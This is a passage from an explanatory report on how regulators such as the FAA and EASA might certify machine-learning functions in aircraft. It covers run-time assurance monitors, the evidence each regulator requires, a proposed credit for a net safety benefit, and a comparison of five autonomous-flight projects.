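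A better test would compare ground collisions per flying hour in F-16s with and without the system. DefenceTalk reports 34 such accidents in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, or about 2.6 a year, but the number of aircraft and the way they fly have changed since then. For new autonomous aircraft, operators could also record every override, every alert that ended without a fallback and every period in which a fallback was unavailable. If a drone spends 5% of its flying time out of reach of any landing site, a perfect record of diversions does not show what would happen during that time.

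## What evidence regulators accept

A manufacturer that wants to rely on a monitor and fallback can follow ASTM's standard, but the standard doesn't bind any regulator. ASTM publishes a standard once its members agree on the text. A regulator may then accept it as a means of compliance, which is a recognised way of showing that a design meets a particular rule. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the FAA and EASA both recognise DO-178C in this way in their guidance for airborne software. Before approving an aircraft, the regulator also has to examine how the applicant applied the standard to that design.

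### The standing of run-time assurance

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, describes how the agency planned to handle learned functions in aircraft. It lists run-time assurance as a research topic. The FAA names several standards that it expects to apply or extend to AI, including DO-178C and ARP4754, but ASTM's F3269 is not among them.

The FAA also lists three questions that research on run-time assurance must answer:

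- **Did the designer build the evaluation model correctly?** This is the part that judges the function's output. In the fog landing, it includes the limits on the approach path and the satellite position that the monitor compares with the network's estimate.
- **If the fallback can guarantee safe performance, why is it only the backup?** A go-around is easy to defend, because it keeps the aircraft safe but never lands it. If a conventional autopilot could land in the same fog just as safely, there would be no reason to install the network. The applicant therefore has to explain what the fallback cannot do.
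- **How confident can anyone be in the fallback's guarantee?** The FAA gives no figure. As with monitor coverage, showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The FAA also describes the method more narrowly than ASTM does. Its roadmap describes monitoring a system's output to keep it below a preset threshold, and suggests that this may be extended to learned functions. The related research milestone, due at the end of 2025, was to evaluate monitoring with a digital twin, a computer model that receives the same inputs as the real system. A digital twin can reveal a fault only if it accurately predicts correct behaviour, and nobody has a model that does this for a camera looking at an unfamiliar runway.

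Hobbs and colleagues argued that with run-time assurance, a developer could retrain the function without repeating the safety work, since the monitor and fallback would stay the same. This is one of the main attractions of the approach, but it conflicts with the FAA's roadmap. There the agency says that each new version of a learned function must go through safety assurance, though it wants methods in which the effort is proportionate to the change. An applicant might persuade the FAA that an unchanged monitor makes a short review sufficient, but the agency does not promise this in the roadmap.

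The FAA also sponsored a broader study, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026). It assessed run-time assurance and contingency management (planning what the aircraft does after a failure) as ways to reduce risk. The study treats run-time assurance as useful but recommends new standards and certification processes for AI, and more research on real-time monitoring. The project ended in September 2024, so the report is weak evidence of what the FAA would accept now.

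American applicants do not have to wait for general acceptance. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) describes an industry panel at which Jon Damush, chief executive of the avionics company uAvionix, pointed to a recurring phrase in the regulations, "in a manner acceptable to the Administrator". Damush called it a skeleton key, because an applicant who can demonstrate safety can get a new technology approved. On this basis, a maker could propose ASTM's standard for its own aircraft. The FAA's agreement would apply only to that project, so the next applicant would have to make its own case.

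Bezzecchi and colleagues list run-time monitors among the emerging methods that EASA, the European regulator, is exploring as possible means of compliance. A more serious obstacle is that EASA refuses to lower the rigour for a learned component inside a larger system, which is the purpose of run-time assurance. The agency does accept a similar argument for keeping drones inside their permitted area, where an independent termination path can compensate for an autopilot that strays too often. But that rule deals with one hazard and allows the maker to sacrifice the aircraft.

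Regulators have also approved aircraft with automatic fallbacks, and Garmin Autoland is the clearest civil example. Its approval shows that a maker can certify a sophisticated fallback. But Autoland takes over from a pilot, who is licensed separately, so its approval does not establish that the same fallback would exempt an unproven network from scrutiny.

### The FAA's project-by-project approach

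The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned functions that stay fixed in service. The regulations require a system to perform its intended function and the maker to reduce the risk from its failures to an acceptable level, whatever technology the system uses. But there is no agreement on what evidence would show that a learned function meets these requirements. The usual analysis of failure modes, for instance, starts from a list of ways a part can go wrong, and the FAA concedes that nobody may be able to identify a learned function's abnormal behaviour in advance.

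The FAA fills this gap one project at a time. The agency and the applicant write an issue paper, which records a novel problem and the evidence that would resolve it. If the regulations themselves do not fit the design, the FAA can add special conditions, which are extra rules for that aircraft.

Collins Aerospace was an early user of this process, applying it to its Recommended Cruise Level function, in which a compact neural network replaces a slower conventional calculation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins began with a white paper that described the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results against the function's requirements. The FAA then approved an issue paper on how this evidence could satisfy the rules for several types of equipment.

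Evans reports that Kyle Ford of Collins said on the panel that the work took more than a year. Collins chose a modest function that added no new capability because it wanted to test the certification process. Even at DAL D, the FAA gave the network no relief for being one component of a larger system. The project shows that the agency can agree on evidence for a neural network, but not how much more evidence a network that steers the aircraft would need.

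The FAA wants applicants to start with functions like this and move to more critical ones as experience grows. It planned to publish general lessons from several projects, first in position papers on particular uses in the first quarter of 2026 and later in advisory circulars, its usual form of general guidance. It set no date for the circulars. In 2024 it thought the United States and other countries might agree on methods for highly critical learned functions between 2027 and 2029. It gave low priority to functions that keep learning in flight, since nobody can approve each version before it flies.

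The evidence required depends as much on the type of aircraft as on the function. The FAA demands the most evidence for scheduled passenger flights and much less for experimental aircraft and small drones. It says DAL D may be appropriate for a system on a small drone even if the system's failure could lead to loss of control. The same failure in an airliner would usually call for DAL A. A company could therefore get approval for a learned planner on a small drone and still have almost none of the evidence it would need for an airliner.

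The FAA also refuses to treat software as a member of the crew. Its roadmap says that an AI system can do an autopilot's work but cannot be a copilot, because it cannot be responsible for anything. When software takes over a pilot's task, responsibility for that task moves to the designer. A manufacturer that relies on a human supervisor therefore has to state which tasks remain with that person and prove the rest safe as it would for any other automation. EASA, in contrast, describes its Level 2B as human-AI teaming, in which the person and the system pursue a shared goal. A manufacturer may therefore need to describe the division of tasks differently to each regulator, even for the same function.

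### EASA's general framework

EASA is writing general rules for AI before it adapts them to particular kinds of aviation. It published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 as a draft open to public comment. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act.

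EASA's draft covers Levels 1 and 2, where a person makes the decisions or oversees them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics among the draft's subjects. EASA told Halldale that the framework would at first limit how critical an AI system may be and would prohibit safety-related systems from learning in operation. Developers would have to retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change. Operators would have to monitor its performance in service, using measurable indicators to detect any decline.

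Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. On 10 September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, is meant to connect the general framework to the rules for each field. Under EASA's terms of reference, the affected regulations include those on aircrew, air traffic control, aerodromes and ground handling. Until both proposals become rules, NPA 2025-07 gives applicants a good idea of what EASA will ask for but no new legal route to approval.

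Applicants can still seek approval in the meantime. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA uses special conditions and certification review items (its counterpart to the FAA's issue papers) based on its concept papers. Several manufacturers had already applied, and EASA expected to give the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. These applications had to stay within the limits of the 2024 guidance.

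The newest of those papers, Proposed Issue 03, appeared on 3 June 2026, and EASA took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3, as well as reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, in which software reasons from an explicit store of knowledge. It also includes the idea of delegating oversight to a machine. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the essay on the proposal's opening chapters, describes the proposal's aim as "bounded and managed uncertainty". The maker shows that behaviour stays within declared operating conditions instead of tracing it to requirements.

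That reasoning is close to the case for run-time assurance, but EASA also scrutinizes the model. EASA goes further for AI tools that companies use on the ground, and says in its September conference paper that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An engineer can do this by checking every line of an AI-written test report, but a monitor in flight usually checks only whether the aircraft would break a limit.

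### Credit for a net safety benefit

A safety assessment normally counts the harm that a function could do and ignores the accidents it might prevent. As a result, a system that would save many aircraft from flying into the ground may never enter service because its maker cannot show that the system's failures are rare enough.

According to the essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's June paper proposes to give credit for such benefits. If the maker can demonstrate that an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the system's required assurance level by one. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions and could not take the level below a set floor. A dedicated EASA board would decide each case. These terms come from the essay and should be treated as provisional, because EASA's own announcement of the paper does not mention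 the credit, and its conference paper says only that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit.

A function whose failure would be hazardous normally needs DAL B, which EASA's current guidance rules out for learned components. A one-level reduction, to DAL C, would bring the function within the range the guidance allows and the scope of the draft industry standard for learned functions. The essay does not say whether EASA would let an applicant use the credit in this way. The credit would not help the fog landing, because that failure condition is catastrophic.

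The difficulty is demonstrating the benefit. Suppose a certain kind of accident happens once in a million flight hours and a new function would prevent half of those accidents, saving one aircraft every two million hours. If the function's own failures destroyed one aircraft every ten million hours, the benefit would be five times the harm, but at one every two million hours there would be no net benefit.

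A development assurance level (DAL) does not provide the failure rate needed for this comparison. To show with 95% confidence that the function causes fewer than one accident in two million hours, the maker would need about six million hours without such an accident. A thousand airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate those hours in two years. A catastrophic failure condition would require far more, three billion hours.

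The maker could collect some of those hours before the function has any authority. According to the essay, EASA's paper allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real flights to gather data. A landing network, for example, could estimate its position on every approach while the pilot or a conventional autopilot flew the aircraft. Engineers could then look for approaches on which the network would have steered the wrong way.

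Shadow flights would reveal many errors of perception, but the network's commands would not change the aircraft's path. If it were flying the aircraft and steered slightly left, the next image would show the runway from a different angle, which might lead to a larger error. The trial also could not show how pilots would behave once they relied on the network. The number of accidents prevented, the other half of the calculation, is no easier to establish. For example, there are disputes over how many pilots Auto GCAS has saved.

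### Five projects compared

The five projects in the table all aim to let an aircraft carry out part of a flight without a pilot's hands on the controls. Each row gives a dated milestone, and the Reliable Robotics, Wisk and EHang programmes may have progressed since the dates shown.

| Project | Architecture | Human role | Approval sought | Stage and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin Pilot | A flight-control computer, with a separate system that interprets air traffic control | In tests, a pilot on board authorises actions and can take over | Approval under the rules for small aeroplanes, from New Zealand first | Company says it completed the third software review, August 2026 |
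| Reliable Robotics | An autopilot that stays engaged throughout the flight, fitted to a Cessna Caravan | A remote pilot supervises | FAA approval of a change to an existing aircraft | Company said the FAA had accepted its certification plan, June 2023 |
| Wisk Generation 6 | Rule-based decision software in a purpose-built air taxi | A supervisor on the ground, no pilot on board | FAA type certificate | Company reported the first flight, December 2025 |
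| EHang EH216-S | Automatic flight along preset routes | Staff at a ground control centre, no pilot on board | Chinese type certificate | Chinese regulator issued the certificate, October 2023 |
| Embraer Enhanced Takeoff System | Automatic control of the take-off rotation and initial climb | Pilots on board | FAA approval of a change to the E195-E2 airliner | FAA proposed special conditions, 27 October 2026 |

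The EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft, has gone furthest of the five in gaining regulatory approval. The Chinese regulator issued special conditions for it in 2022 and a type certificate, which approves the aircraft's design, in 2023. In March 2025 it certified two companies to operate the aircraft commercially. This is the strongest evidence that a regulator will approve a passenger aircraft with no pilot aboard. But the preset routes remove many of the decisions an autonomous function would otherwise make, and a Chinese certificate does not oblige the FAA or EASA to accept the design.

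Merlin's project is more relevant to learned functions because its communication system uses machine learning to interpret spoken instructions, and can turn a heading, altitude or airspeed into a command for the flight-control computer. *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (Ryan, 2026) describes the stages of the software review. New Zealand's regulator accepted the plans for the software in 2023. Merlin announced the second stage for the flight-control computer in October 2025. In August 2026 it announced the third, which covered both systems and examined whether Merlin had tested the software against its requirements.

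Merlin also said it had closed an issue paper on the machine learning, having agreed with the regulator on what evidence the learned functions will need. This agreement is valuable because uncertainty about the evidence can stall a project for years, but it doesn't mean Merlin has supplied it. Ryan notes that the review is not final certification. The FAA is taking part so that it can consider validating a New Zealand approval for use in the United States.

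Reliable Robotics made a similar announcement when the FAA accepted its certification plan, saying that the plan relied on existing regulations and needed no special conditions or exemptions. An accepted plan settles which rules apply and how the applicant intends to meet them, but the tests and analysis still have to succeed. Wisk's first flight proves even less about certification, because an experimental aircraft can fly long before its maker has satisfied the rules for carrying passengers.

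Automation can need new rules even when the difficulty has nothing to do with machine learning, as with Embraer's automated takeoff system for the E195-E2. According to Daleo (2026), in *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*, existing regulations assume that a pilot raises the nose by hand for takeoff, a step called rotation. The FAA's proposed conditions therefore cover how much runway the aircraft may need when the rotation speed varies, including after an engine failure, and require that the system introduce no unsafe flying characteristics.

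Rotating at too high a speed uses extra runway. Suppose an aircraft should rotate at 75 m/s and is accelerating at 2 m/s². If the system waits until 77 m/s, the aircraft uses another 76 m of runway. With an engine out and the acceleration down to 1 m/s², the same 2 m/s excess uses 152 m. Flight tests can measure how much the system's timing varies, so an applicant can support a claim about timing without inspecting every possible output. Even so, the FAA took five years from Embraer's application in 2021 to propose the criteria.

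### Where developers use machine learning

Developers who want approval soon tend to keep machine learning out of the functions that control the aircraft. Wisk has described its decision software as logic-driven and procedural, with deterministic outcomes. The word "procedural" distinguishes this software from a trained network, which can also be deterministic. Ford noted that Collins's models, for example, are frozen after training and always give the same output for the same input. A deterministic network can still be wrong, for example by consistently placing the runway thirty metres too far left in a certain light.

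Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing an electric air taxi, told the panel that only three functions in the company's autonomy software use machine learning: navigation without satellite positioning, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. All three interpret the surroundings, and the rest of the software uses conventional methods. Evans reports that in a demonstration the aircraft detected an unexpected object on a taxiway and stopped without pilot input.

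This division keeps the commands in software that engineers can trace, but those commands depend on the output of the learned perception functions. If obstacle detection misses a vehicle, correct conventional code will steer towards it. Durand answered that layers of hardware and software detect a fault in the model, alert the pilot and switch to a safe mode. Joby would have to prove the monitors' coverage of model failures for the kind of perception that is hardest to monitor.

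Large data sets provide less evidence of safety than they may appear to. Damush said that engineers at Iris Automation flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train a camera system to detect traffic. Encounters used for training cannot also count as test evidence. Even if the company had reserved all 17,000 for testing, and the system had detected the other aircraft every time, the company could claim with 95% confidence only that the system misses fewer than about one in 5,700.

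### What each architecture saves and what it costs

The projects suggest that using a different architecture mostly changes what an applicant needs evidence about, and rarely reduces the total amount of evidence needed.

Separation has saved applicants the most work so far. Collins did not have to show that its network almost never recommends a poor altitude, because a poor recommendation wastes fuel and a pilot can ignore it. The safety case must instead establish that the consequences are that small. This is harder for a system such as Merlin's, because a misheard heading can become a command to turn, and the safety case then depends on the pilot noticing the error.

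Evidence from a learned function's data, training and tests replaces the tracing of requirements to individual weights. Durand said it is hard but manageable to prove that training data represent all the weather, lighting and geometry an aircraft will meet. The FAA and EASA have begun to accept such evidence for low-criticality functions.

With a human supervisor, the maker does not have to foresee every situation, but trials must show that ordinary crews can do what the safety case requires of them. The FAA treats this as a human factors question, to be settled with the methods it already uses for other automation. Regulators are therefore familiar with supervisors, but the evidence can still be hard to obtain. EASA, for example, could not establish that one pilot alone in cruise would be as safe as two.

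In principle, run-time assurance would reduce the work of proving safety the most, because the maker would not have to prove anything about the function inside it. Regulators have not yet let an applicant omit that proof for a learned function in a critical role. An applicant who chose this architecture today would have to prove the monitor, the fallback and their independence, and would probably also need evidence about the learned function. The extra work might still be worthwhile, because an assured fallback reduces the harm if that evidence turns out to be wrong.

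EASA's current guidance excludes the fog-landing system because its network would need DAL A. The FAA's roadmap has no such blanket exclusion, and the agency could open an issue paper, but it would probably encourage the maker to start with something less critical. The maker could first offer the network as a display that marks the runway while the pilot lands by other means, then collect data on thousands of approaches before seeking approval for the network to steer the aircraft.
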